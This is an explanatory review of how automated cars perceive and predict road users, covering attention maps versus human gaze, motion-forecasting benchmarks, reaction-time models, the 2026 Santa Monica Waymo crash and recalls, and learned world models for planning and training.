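Attention weights, which engineers often display as a heat map over the image, determine how the network combines what the camera has already recorded. The heat map looks very much like a map of where a person looked, but gaze determines what the eye records in detail. A driver who isn't looking at a cyclist has no fine detail on the cyclist, whereas an image patch that receives almost no weight in one layer is still available and may receive a lot in the next.

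A person also looks at one point at a time, while a network has a separate map for every set of weights in every layer, so someone who wants to make a point can usually find a map that supports it. The weights have to add up to 1, so some of the weight can land on patches with no useful information. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had to blank out two corners of the attention maps because the weights there were high whatever the picture showed.

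A large weight doesn't guarantee an effect on the car either, because later layers may not use the information. In the driving model whose internal features revealed a hazard, the planned path still hit it, roughly as a human driver can look at a hazard without seeing it.

### Choosing regions to view in detail

Some networks choose where to look, much closer to the way human gaze works. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) built one called AdaptiveNN, described in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*. It starts with a quick pass over a shrunken copy of the whole image. A decision network then picks a square region, a larger network processes that region in detail, and the result updates a running description of the scene. After each look, the system estimates how much another look would help and stops when the estimate falls below a set threshold.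 It learned where to look from its success at the task, without recordings of human gaze.

On Swedish road photographs, AdaptiveNN recognised traffic signs about as accurately as a standard network that scored 90.2%. It used about 2.7 billion calculations per image instead of 76 billion, or 28 times fewer. Wang and colleagues also compared the regions it picked in everyday photographs with the gaze of about 60 people. These regions matched the group's gaze at least as well as an average individual's gaze did.

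The resemblance was a by-product, and nobody used the system to drive a car. On the road, the saving in computation could allow lower latency or finer images. But like a person, a system that selects where to look can miss a hazard if its quick first pass contains no hint of it. If that pass shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height, debris 10 pixels high shrinks to 2.5 pixels, and the system may never look there. The switching network tested by Weng and Yun is better evidence that selective detail can help driving, although it didn't have to find the traffic lights itself.

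### Training a network on human gaze

In *AEGIS*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a driving program improves when it attends to what people attend to. Twenty people wearing virtual-reality headsets drove six scenarios in the CARLA simulator, producing 1.2 million frames with gaze positions. The team trained one network to predict where people look, then trained a driving agent by trial and error, penalizing it early in training when its attention weights differed from the predicted gaze. The agent controlled only the accelerator and brake.

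In a simulated town it had not seen before, the guided agent completed 62% of car-following trials without a crash, compared with 18% for the same agent without guidance. For left turns across oncoming traffic, the figures were 65% and 33%. In the training town, both agents had scored 71% on left turns. The attention maps suggest that the unguided agent got worse because it had attended to the pavement instead of the oncoming car, and the pavement looked different in the new town.

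The team also tested guidance from other sources in four scenarios with hidden road users. One alternative used maps of the regions that most affected the network's own output, and another used random maps. The table gives the share of trials completed without a crash.

| Scenario | Predicted human gaze | Network's own maps | Random maps | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian visible early, then hidden by cars | 66% | 63% | 23% | 21% |
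| Pedestrian fully hidden by cars | 72% | 63% | 43% | 59% |
| Hidden car at a junction | 84% | 83% | 72% | 75% |
| Oncoming car visible through gaps | 79% | 77% | 65% | 70% |

Guidance helped, but most of the benefit didn't require human gaze. Results with human gaze and with the network's own maps differed by 1 to 3 points in three scenarios and by 9 in the fourth, while results for the gaze-guided agent typically varied by 7 to 14 points between training runs. Using the network's own maps roughly doubled the training time, so human gaze may be the more efficient source.

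Copying human attention more closely wasn't clearly better. Agents with more humanlike attention earned higher rewards in left turns, but in car following the link could have been due to chance. In left turns, the successful agent put 33.5% of its attention on cars, compared with 22% for predicted human gaze. Human gaze seems to have been a useful early hint about what matters.

AEGIS improved simulated driving from a very low base, but its agent still failed more than a third of its car-following trials, which is far worse than an ordinary driver. The agent also received images in which the simulator had already labelled every pixel with a category such as road, car or pedestrian. When another network estimated those labels from ordinary images, the agent succeeded in 57% of car-following trials and 55% of left turns.

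### Marking the object that matters

In *Focus Drive*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026) trained their network with human judgements about relevance instead of gaze. In 13.1% of the training scenes, a person chose the object that mattered most from candidates suggested by software. The network learned to describe the object in words, identify the image patch that contained it, and then produce a driving plan and a path.

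On the NAVSIM benchmark, the system scored 91.1, compared with 90.2 for a version that reasoned only in words. The gain was larger, 1.3 points, before a final round of training that rewarded good driving scores. Also before that round, a version that gave the object's position as written coordinates scored 88.3, compared with 88.9 for the one that pointed to the patch. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from feeding the visual content of the patch back into the reasoning.

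The 0.9-point gain is real but small, and the benchmark replays recorded drives in which other road users don't react to the car. The system used only a front camera, so the benchmark couldn't show whether it would attend to a cyclist coming from behind. As a separate task, Liu and colleagues trained the network to predict drivers' gaze, and it beat earlier systems on most measures. But the better planning came from marks for important objects, so that improvement doesn't show that imitating gaze makes a car drive better.

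### Resemblance without driving

Zhang's study measured only how closely models match people in where they look. It tested two vision-language models, which are networks trained on images and text together, on 4,887 photographs. Neither had special training on gaze. Each model listed the places it would look, either to find a named object or to remember the scene, and Zhang compared the answers with the fixations of people doing the same tasks.

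The models' answers changed with the task much as people's gaze did. When the object was in the picture, the search answers of one model, Qwen, correlated at 0.73 (1 is a perfect match) with the gaze of people searching and only 0.15 with the gaze of people memorising. When the object was absent, the figures were 0.45 and 0.19, so the model must have used knowledge of where such objects usually are. Maps built from the models' internal attention weights matched human gaze less well than the models' written answers did, which is another reason not to treat the weights as gaze.

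In searches, the order in which the models listed places matched the order of human fixations barely better than a shuffled order would. Qwen often decided that the object was absent before listing places where it might have been, so those lists were not records of a search. Zhang suggests that knowing where an object might be could help automated cars watch places where hazards may emerge. This is plausible, but the study used still photographs, and the dataset's designers had left out people and animals. A test for driving would need moving scenes with pedestrians.

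### Checks for a tester

Gaze data are most useful alongside a record of what the driver did. A tester can report the share of relevant road users the driver looked at and the time before the first look, then check whether the driver slowed down or gave way. Braking for a cyclist shows that the driver saw them, even without looking directly at them, while a driver who looks and then accelerates may not have noticed the cyclist.

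Gaze tracking in the study by Stapel and colleagues was typically off by 1.2°, or about a metre at 50 m, so researchers can't always tell whether a driver looked at a cyclist or the car alongside. For a machine, an attention map can suggest which regions to investigate, but the tester needs to change those regions to find out whether they affect the driving.

Masking does this. For a driving network, a basic version has four steps.

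1. Choose a scene in which one object should change the driving, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.
2. Run the network and record the speed it plans for the next few seconds.
3. Replace the pedestrian with realistic empty road and run it again.
4. Restore the pedestrian, replace an equally large area that shouldn't matter, such as a shopfront, and run it a third time.

Removing the pedestrian from the image should raise the planned speed, while removing the shopfront should hardly change it. If neither edit has an effect, the network is probably not using the pedestrian to plan its speed. If both do, it may be reacting to irrelevant scenery or to traces of the editing. A plain grey square is a poor mask because it leaves such traces. This test could have revealed that the agent relied on the pavement before it was driven in a new town. The test can be slow because each masked region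 needs another run of the network, but testers can do it offline.

Vater and colleagues recommend testing human drivers in simulators that hide part of the view and keep the hidden area moving with the driver's gaze. Hiding the centre shows what drivers can do with peripheral vision alone, and hiding the periphery shows how much they lose without it. The masking has to last more than a few seconds, because experienced drivers can steer that long with no vision at all.

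A missed-object audit starts with a list of every road user that should have affected the driving and counts how many the driver or machine failed to respond to. The list has to come from an independent source, because a list from the car's own detector would leave out anything the detector missed. The Delft study had this limitation, since its cameras covered only 62° and road users they didn't detect never entered the results. Testers can build a better list after the drive from lidar and later frames, in which a hidden cyclist may have come into full view, and have two people judge independently which road users were relevant.

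The audit should count road users and gaps in detection as well as frames. Suppose a camera films a pedestrian for ten seconds at 30 frames a second and the network detects them in 270 of the 300 frames. Its score is 90%, but if the 30 missed frames were consecutive, the network missed the pedestrian for one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m.

Audits also need to be large. If a network misses none of 300 independent road users, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. Supporting a claim of one miss in 10,000 would take about 30,000 road users without a miss in each condition, such as night or rain, for which the carmaker makes the claim.

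## Testing prediction of what other road users will do

A child standing behind a parked van covers no pixels, and no increase in resolution changes that. Suppose the child steps into the road when a car is 20 m away, or only 10 m away. The stopping-distance formula, with braking at 7 m/s², gives these results:

| Speed | Latency | Stopping distance | Child 20 m ahead | Child 10 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
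| 50 km/h | 1 second | 28 m | hit at 37 km/h | hit at 50 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 0.2 seconds | 17 m | car stops in time | hit at 34 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 1 second | 13 m | car stops in time | hit at 24 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 0.2 seconds | 7 m | car stops in time | car stops in time |

If a child steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the faster reaction saves the child. At 10 m, the approach speed matters more, because a slow-reacting driver at 30 km/h hits the child at a lower speed than a fast-reacting machine at 50 km/h. A driver who slows to 30 km/h beside parked vans has predicted, before seeing anyone, that someone might step out.

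### How drivers anticipate hazards

Drivers use cues that come before a hazard. A ball rolling into the road suggests that a child is running after it. A pedestrian's turned head shows whether they have checked for traffic, and brake lights three cars ahead suggest that the next car will soon slow down too. Place and time are also cues, such as a school at half past eight in the morning. Britt and colleagues found that drivers also respond to which way a pedestrian is facing.

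Hazard-perception tests measure how well drivers predict what other road users will do. Learner drivers in Great Britain have had to pass one since 2002. They watch 14 video clips and click when they see a hazard starting to develop, and earlier clicks earn more points. Someone could catch every hazard by clicking constantly, so the software gives no points for a clip with a suspicious pattern of clicks.

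Experienced drivers generally respond earlier than novices, but some clips separate the two groups poorly. If a hazard appears without warning, the clip mostly measures reaction speed. Clips separate the groups better when a cue precedes the hazard and the viewer has to know what the cue means.

Some researchers stop a driving video just as the hazard begins and ask the viewer what happens next, so reaction speed doesn't affect the score. A tester could run the same clips through a car's software and check whether its predictions include what actually happened, and what probability it assigned to that outcome.

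### Reaction time and surprise

The table assumes that drivers react in one second, but reaction times vary with the situation. In 2000, Marc Green proposed standard values of about 0.7 seconds for expected events, 1.25 for unexpected ones such as brake lights, and 1.5 for sudden intrusions. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* that fixed values like these don't work on real roads. In earlier experiments, average response times to a braking car ahead had ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the two cars explained 88% of the variance.

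It's also hard to decide when to start timing a driver's response. If the car ahead brakes for a red light, the driver behind expects it and may not need to brake for several seconds. Timing from the moment the brake lights come on would make that driver look dangerously slow.

Engström and his co-authors, who work at Waymo, measure response time from the first surprising evidence instead. In their account, a driver begins with a belief, for example that the car ahead will keep going. The driver brakes or swerves once enough evidence against that belief has built up, so the response is faster when the evidence builds up quickly.

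To measure this, two people watched video of each event and marked two moments. The first was the earliest surprising sign, such as brake lights on a motorway with no traffic ahead. The second was when the closing gap had become unmistakable, which the team defined as the image of the car ahead growing by 0.05 radians per second. A car 1.8 m wide reaches that rate at 20 m if the gap is closing at 40 km/h, and at 10 m if it is closing at 10 km/h. The time between the two moments is the ramp-up time.

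The videos came from a study that recorded more than 3,000 Americans in their own daily driving. The team sampled rear-end crashes and near-crashes and examined 60 of them. They dropped 14 in which the driver had looked away and ten for other reasons, including five in which the driver never responded. The remaining 36 gave

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

with both times in seconds. If the evidence arrives all at once, the driver responds after 0.63 seconds, and if it takes two seconds to build up, after about 1.6.

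The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so the formula explains only about 30% of the variation between events. It did better at predicting average response times from four simulator studies that the team had not used to build it. In the fastest of these scenarios, drivers took 1.04 seconds on average and the formula predicted 0.94. In the slowest, they took 3.16 seconds and it predicted 2.36. The formula explained 62% of the variance across the four averages, while a fixed 1.25 seconds would have been much too short for three of them. However, there were only four averages, and three of the scenarios had longer ramp-up times than any of the 36 events.

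Even with the shortest response time of 0.63 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 22.5 m to stop, which is too far if the hidden child is 20 m away. This is an extrapolation, since Engström and colleagues fitted their formula only to rear-end conflicts. The formula also predicts when a driver acts but not how. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator study of how drivers choose and carry out an evasive manoeuvre.

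Labelling videos by hand is slow, so Engström's team also demonstrated a version that calculates surprise automatically. A network called MultiPath predicted probabilities for where a car in the next lane would be one second later. The surprise is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the network gave to the car's actual position. With logarithms to base 2, an event with a 50% probability has one bit of surprise, and a one-in-a-thousand event has about ten. The simulated driver adds up the surprise over time and swerves or brakes when the total passes a threshold.

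According to *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), developers could use such scores both to analyse recorded drives and inside the car while it is driving. Waymo (2026) has built a newer reference driver model on the same framework. Calculating the scores requires a network that can forecast what other road users will do, which a self-driving car also needs to plan.

### How a car forecasts motion

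Motion forecasting means predicting the possible future paths of other road users, with a probability for each. A typical system works like this:

1. It collects the recent positions, speeds and headings of every road user it is tracking, often over the last second or so, along with a map of lanes, crossings and traffic lights.
2. A network, usually a transformer, relates each road user to the others and to the map. A pedestrian's next move may depend on a nearby crossing and on whether an approaching car is slowing down.
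3. For each road user, the network produces several candidate paths, commonly six. Each path is a list of positions over the next few seconds, often with a margin of uncertainty that widens with time.
4. The network gives each path a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1.
5. The planning software compares the car's own options with these paths, and the whole calculation repeats several times a second.

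Developers train the network on recorded traffic, where they know what happened next. If the network had to predict a single path, it would learn to average the possible ones. If half the pedestrians at a corner turn left and half turn right, it would predict a path straight ahead, which nobody takes. Many developers avoid this by having the network predict several paths and correcting only the one closest to the real path, so the others can cover other possibilities.

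An automated car can't observe other road users' intentions, so it has to infer them from movement, context and traffic rules, as Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. They also distinguish methods that treat other road users as a fixed part of the environment from methods that model how they influence each other.

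Forecasting each vehicle separately ignores how drivers influence each other. Suppose a van and a taxi meet at a gap wide enough for one, and each has a 50% chance of going first. If the network forecasts them separately, multiplying the forecasts gives a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait. Both figures are far too high, because real drivers almost always work out who goes first. Joint forecasting instead predicts pairs of paths, such as "the van goes and the taxi waits".

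A self-driving car also influences what other road users do. For example, a pedestrian is more likely to cross if the car slows down. A planner that ignores this and waits until every path is clear may never get through a busy crossing.

### Choosing a speed from two possible paths

Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The forecast gives a probability of 0.9 that she stays there and 0.1 that she steps out when the car is 12 m away. The car has a latency of 0.2 seconds and can brake at 7 m/s².

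At 50 km/h the car needs 17 m to stop, so if the pedestrian steps out, it hits her at 29 km/h. At 40 km/h it needs 11 m and stops before reaching her. Driving a 40 m stretch at 40 km/h instead of 50 takes about 0.7 seconds longer.

A planner can compare the two by treating a collision as equivalent to some amount of delay. It should slow down whenever that delay, multiplied by the probability of the collision, exceeds 0.7 seconds. With a probability of 0.1, it should slow down if avoiding the collision is worth more than seven seconds of delay, and even with a probability of one in 10,000, it should do so if avoiding the collision is worth more than about two hours. A planner that considered only the most likely path would keep going at 50 km/h in both cases.

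The forecast has to come early enough for the car to slow down before the pedestrian steps out. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds and 17 m, so the car has to start braking when it is 29 m from her, while she is still standing on the pavement. If the network gives the second path a realistic probability only once her foot is on the road, it is too late for the car to slow down in advance.

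### Scoring a forecast

Researchers score forecasts on large collections of recorded traffic such as the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and Argoverse. In Waymo's version the network gets about one second of history and has to predict the next eight. The usual measures are simple distances:

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Average displacement error | Average distance between the predicted and the real position over the whole path | Whether the error was in a dangerous direction |
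| Final displacement error | The same distance at the last moment only | Everything before the end |
| Miss rate | Share of cases in which no predicted path ends close enough to the real one (within 2 m on Argoverse) | How bad the misses were |

Benchmarks usually apply these measures to whichever of the six paths was closest to the actual one. Motion Transformer, a leading network in 2022, had an average error of about 0.6 m and a final error of about 1.2 m on Waymo's test, and it missed in about 13% of cases. Newer networks do somewhat better.

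Scoring the closest path makes sense for training, since a network shouldn't lose points for covering several possibilities. But the score doesn't depend on the probability the network gave that path. A network that gave a 2% probability to the pedestrian stepping out scores as well on that case as one that gave it 90%, although a planner might ignore the 2%. One Argoverse measure corrects for this by adding (1 − *p*)² to the final error, where *p* is the probability of the closest path. That adds 0.96 for the first network and 0.01 for the second.

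Averaging the errors causes a bigger problem, because most people on pavements stay there. A network might be 0.2 m off for each of 999 pedestrians who stay on the pavement and 3 m off for one who steps into the road, giving an average error of 0.203 m. Predicting that one pedestrian as accurately as the others would reduce the average by less than 3 mm, while predicting the others one centimetre more accurately would reduce it by about 10 mm. A developer who optimised the average could therefore neglect the pedestrian who steps into the road.

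The direction of an error also matters, because a one-metre error along the pavement is harmless, but one across the kerb can affect whether the car brakes. The child behind the van may be missing from the average, because a benchmark can score only road users whose positions the recording car tracked.

A more useful report would give the share of pedestrians stepping into the road for whom the network had predicted this with a meaningful probability at least a second and a half beforehand. It would also give the share of false alarms among those who stayed on the pavement. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about ten needless alarms for every real one among those 1,000 pedestrians. That is tolerable if the car responds by easing off briefly, but not if it brakes hard.

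Good forecasts also have to lead to good driving. Rahmani and colleagues note that popular simulators mostly move the surrounding traffic by simple rules or by replaying recorded paths. In a replay, a pedestrian doesn't react if the car speeds up. Testers need closed-loop tests, in which the scene reacts to the car, to find out whether a car that forecasts well can also negotiate with people.

### Reasoning about road users nobody can see

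A car can plan for a hidden child by assuming that one is there. The software marks the areas the car's sensors can't see, places an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of each, and checks whether the car could avoid a collision if that pedestrian ran out.

Say the edge of the van is *y* metres to the side of the car's path and the child moves at speed *u*, so the child enters the path after *y*/*u* seconds. To avoid hitting the child with its front, a car at speed *v* must either stop before reaching the child or get past before the child enters the path. It can always do one or the other if

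*v* ≤ 2*a*(*y*/*u* − *t*)

where *a* is the braking deceleration and *t* is the latency. For a child walking briskly at 2 m/s, a gap of 1 m and a machine with a latency of 0.2 seconds, the highest safe speed is 15 km/h. Moving over to leave a gap of 2 m raises it to 40 km/h, so steering away from parked cars can help as much as slowing down. A driver who needs a full second has no safe speed at either distance, and would have to leave 3 m to drive at 25 km/h.

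For a child running at 3 m/s and a gap of 1 m, even the machine would have to slow to 7 km/h. Nobody drives that slowly past every parked car, so people and machines both have to judge where a child is likely to be. The probability they assign to an unseen pedestrian should be much higher outside a school.

The outcome of a crash in Santa Monica, California, depended on this judgement. On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before hitting her. It also reports that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 23 km/h. If both braked at 7 m/s², the car would have started braking about 0.3 seconds earlier than the modelled driver.

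Waymo's comparison gives the modelled driver the same approach speed as the car, so it can show who reacts better once the child appears, but not whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly. Federal investigators at NHTSA are examining whether the car showed "appropriate caution". According to the agency's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The Santa Monica Daily Press reported that the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school.

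In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects to companies calling such crashes physically unavoidable, because a careful and competent driver would have responded to the risk in the surroundings. The figures partly support him. With a latency of 0.2 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car that hits someone at 10 km/h needed only about another half a metre to stop. It would have stopped in time if it had approached at 25 km/h. A driver with a latency of half a second would have had to approach at about 20 km/h to stop in time. Both results assume that the girl would have appeared at the same distance, and nobody outside the investigations knows the exact distances. Waymo's claim about reactions and Koopman's about caution could both be right. The girl had minor injuries, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA.

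A language model can help predict which of the pedestrians a car has detected might step out. *Visionary Co-Driver* (Xiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) presents a warning system that does this for human drivers. Software detects pedestrians in dashcam video, estimates their distance, and determines whether they are on the pavement or the road. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that was already old by then, receives this information as text and identifies the risky pedestrians. A windscreen display outlines them in yellow, and each outline shrinks to a small triangle once an eye tracker detects that the driver has looked. In a study with 41 drivers, the system improved their perception of risks.

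The design has two weaknesses that testers could check for in any similar system. First, the detector found only 57.5% of the pedestrians in a test on about 3,000 labelled sequences, and the language model can't reason about people missing from its input. The team attributed much of the low detection rate to distant pedestrians, who they said are often relatively safe. But they labelled anything beyond 15 m "far", and a driver at 50 km/h with a one-second reaction time needs 28 m to stop. Second, the text given to the language model describes where people are and how they move, but omits cues such as a turned head or a ball. Current models can take images as input, which could restore those cues.

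### How people and machines go wrong

People expect other road users to do the usual thing and are slow to notice when they don't. In one pattern that Engström and colleagues found in the crash data, the car ahead slows down to turn off the road, and the driver behind deliberately closes the gap, expecting the car to be gone in a moment. The car then stops halfway through the turn, perhaps because someone is crossing the side road. The driver behind saw the gap closing all along but had expected it to close, and so was slow to notice that the car had stopped.

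Expectations also depend on where a driver learned to drive. Engström and colleagues suggest that American and French drivers would expect somewhat different things in the same scene. These expectations usually help, because a driver who knows the local habits can act before anything happens. They fail in situations the driver has rarely or never seen, such as a cyclist coming the wrong way down a one-way street.

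Machines can fail to follow signals that people find easy to understand. In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls that appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo issued it after a collision in which a car had been following an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

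A human driver would normally remember that the officer was still there. Engineers have to deliberately design a machine to keep track of a person it can't currently see and to retain the meaning of that person's last signal.

The other recall concerned cars entering closed motorway lanes. Waymo counted eleven such incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none involving a collision or an injury. In one case that Rivers describes, police were slowing all the traffic with a rolling roadblock, and a Waymo tried to overtake them on the shoulder. The car needed to infer why the police were driving slowly as well as predict their paths.

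School buses have been a more persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The law makes drivers wait because children may be crossing out of sight on the far side of the bus, so drivers don't have to predict what those children will do. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses, which may have conflicted with this rule. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the software update had worked, because most of the violations came after it, according to Claims Journal.

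Eye contact is harder to assess. Road users often settle who goes first by looking at each other, or think they do. At 30 m, a pedestrian's head is about 15 pixels high on a camera with 32 pixels per degree, and an eye 3 cm wide covers about two pixels. A driver looking straight at the pedestrian gets at most five or six samples across that eye. The driver is probably relying on head direction and posture, which a camera can also record. The pedestrian has the greater difficulty, because a driverless car has no driver whose gaze they can check.

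Testers can stage most of these situations on a closed track. To test hand signals, an actor dressed as a police officer stops the car, and a van then blocks the car's view of the actor for three seconds. The car should still be waiting after the van has passed. The test should also include people waving to a friend or hailing a taxi, because a car that stopped for every raised arm would pass the first part without distinguishing a police signal from other gestures.

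## Judging what learned world models add

A world model predicts how the whole scene will develop, not only the paths of other road users. The prediction usually depends on the actions the car takes, so a planner could use the model to compare braking now with braking a second later. Developers also use world models to generate artificial roads for training and testing driving programs. All these uses depend on correct predictions, and a wrong prediction can look as realistic as a correct one.

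### How a world model works

A good example is the model that comma.ai used to train openpilot, its driver-assistance program for ordinary cars. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe how it generates five images for each second of driving:

1. **Compress.** One network turns each camera image into a small grid of numbers. An image of 256 by 128 pixels holds 98,304 colour values, and the compressed version holds 2,048.
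2. **Predict.** A second network takes the compressed images from the last two seconds, together with the position that the car's next action will bring it to, and produces the next compressed image.
3. **Decode or score.** If a driving program has to see the result, a decoder turns it back into a picture. A planner could instead score the compressed version directly, for example by how close the car comes to a pedestrian.
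4. **Repeat.** The predicted image joins the history, the oldest one drops out, and the model predicts the next.

To train the second network, the team takes a real compressed image *z* and mixes it with random noise *ε*, using a proportion *τ* between 0 and 1:

*z*_τ = (1 − *τ*)*z* + *τε*

The network *w* receives the mixture, the history *h* and the car's position *p*. Training reduces the error

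‖*w*(*z*_τ, *h*, *p*, *τ*) − (*z* − *ε*)‖²

so the network learns the direction that leads from the noise to the real image. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and moves in that direction in 15 small steps. Different noise gives a different future.

Wayve, a British self-driving company, used a different approach in its first model. *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) converted video, text and actions into a sequence of tokens, much like words in a sentence, and trained a network to predict the next token. The usual error for this prediction is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the network gave to the correct token.

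Both errors are sums over the whole image. In comma.ai's small images, a pedestrian 10 pixels high and 4 wide covers about 0.1% of the image, so leaving the pedestrian out adds very little to either error. Similarly, in motion forecasting, averages over many pedestrians hide rare mistakes.

According to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), some world models predict a compact state, such as which blocks of space around the car will be occupied, without producing images. Others, like GAIA-1, generate video. Predicting a compact state takes less computation, but people can't check the prediction just by watching it.

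### How errors build up

From the second prediction onwards, a world model works partly from its own output. Suppose each step adds an error *e* to the position of the car ahead and multiplies the existing error by *g*. After *n* steps the error is

*e*(*g*ⁿ − 1)/(*g* − 1)

With *e* = 1 cm, *g* = 1.1 and five steps a second, the error is 16 cm after two seconds and 11.6 m after ten. With *g* = 0.9, it never exceeds 10 cm. A model whose old errors shrink at each step can therefore run for a long time, even if it adds a new error every time.

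Developers teach this by training models on flawed input. Goff and colleagues added noise to the past images in 30% of their training samples, without indicating this to the network, and found the step essential. NVIDIA's OmniDreams, which generates driving video for simulators, trained partly on its own generated frames.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) measures the remaining drift in 20-second videos, using a score that compares generated footage with real footage (lower is better). In an early version, the score rose from 109 in the first five seconds to 409 in the last five. After more training, with a teacher model that handled longer clips, it rose from 96 to 268, still nearly tripling. Many emergencies are over within five seconds, but the drift could affect simulations of longer interactions, such as two drivers working out who goes first on a narrow street, which may take 20 seconds.

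### Planning inside the car

The most direct way to plan with a world model is to predict the results of several manoeuvres and choose the best. Drive-WM, the system in *Driving into the Future* (2023), generates video of what several cameras would show for each manoeuvre, then uses scores calculated from the images to select a safer path.

Generating video for every possible manoeuvre is slow. OmniDreams takes 151 milliseconds on 16 data-centre processors to produce about half a second of video from four cameras. Comparing six manoeuvres by generating three seconds of video for each, one after another, would take more than five seconds.

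Newer planners therefore tend not to generate video while driving. NVIDIA, for example, retrained OmniDreams to output the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds without generating video. In 574 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each, the retrained model had a collision rate of 4.2%, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model about five times its size.

This is a promising result, which NVIDIA calls preliminary, but it doesn't show how much the world model contributed, because the two programs also differ in design and size. Most of the improvement came from rear collisions, which fell from 5.3% to 3.0%, while front collisions hardly changed, from 1.0% to 0.9%. Rear collisions are hard to interpret in simulation, because a following car that replays its recorded path can't brake when the car ahead slows down.

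*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by running the same planner with and without the world model's compact state, while keeping the training budget, data and later processing fixed. However, it uses NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded drives, where another planner in its results table scores 94.8, the same as the human drivers in the recordings. This leaves little room for a better planner to stand out. The survey *World Models* (2026) still treats it as an open question how much realistic video improves planning, beyond supplying extra training data.

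### Training a driving program in simulation

The simplest way to train a driving program is to have it copy recorded human driving. But people rarely drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. The program may therefore not know how to recover when its own small errors carry it there.

Goff and colleagues compared this method with two kinds of simulator built from real footage. One estimates the distance of every pixel in a recorded image and redraws the scene from a slightly different position, and the other is the world model. To get correct answers for training, the team also gave the world model a one-second clip from later in the same recording. The model then plans a path back to where the human driver ended up, and the driving program learns to copy that path. This works only offline, because a car on the road doesn't have the later footage.

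They tested the three programs in MetaDrive, a separate simulator:

| | Recordings only | Redrawn images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled in the lane after starting off-centre | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average path error on recorded drives (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The program trained only on recordings had the smallest error on recorded drives and failed most of the driving tests.

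The table also shows that the world model did no better than the redrawn images. The improvement came from practising in a simulator that responded to the program's steering, which the older technique of redrawing images also provided. The case for the world model is mostly about what it could do later. Redrawn images work only within about 4 m of the recorded path, and they assume that the rest of the scene stands still. They also contain smears that reveal how far the simulator has moved the car, and a program can learn to steer by them. To limit this, the team restricted how much information the image network could pass to the steering network.

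comma.ai then gave both simulator-trained programs to a group of 500 openpilot users for about two months. Drivers had the program trained in the world model switched on for 52% of the distance, compared with 48% for the other. That shows that people found it usable, but it isn't a measure of safety. The programs only steered, while a conventional system with radar controlled the speed, and a driver was supervising throughout.

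### Replay and closed-loop tests

Replay testing, also called open-loop testing, compares a program's output with a recording. After every prediction, the test moves on to the next recorded image, as if the car had followed the human driver exactly. A program that steers 2 cm too far left every time gets a small, constant error in this test, but on the road the error would add up until the car left its lane.

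In a closed-loop test, the program's actions determine what it sees next. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the company uses closed-loop simulation for testing and for training by trial and error.

Some tests are only partly closed-loop. The camera view may respond to the car's steering while the other cars still follow their recorded paths. That is enough to test lane keeping, but testing a merge also requires other drivers who make room or refuse to. A report that a car passed a closed-loop test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which road users reacted to the car and what determined their reactions.

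### Testing before release

Waymo's world model, announced in February (Waymo, 2026), is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Waymo adapted it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change a scene by altering the car's route, rearranging the road layout and other road users, or typing a description. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The announcement includes no measurements of how closely the car's behaviour in these scenes matches its behaviour on real roads.

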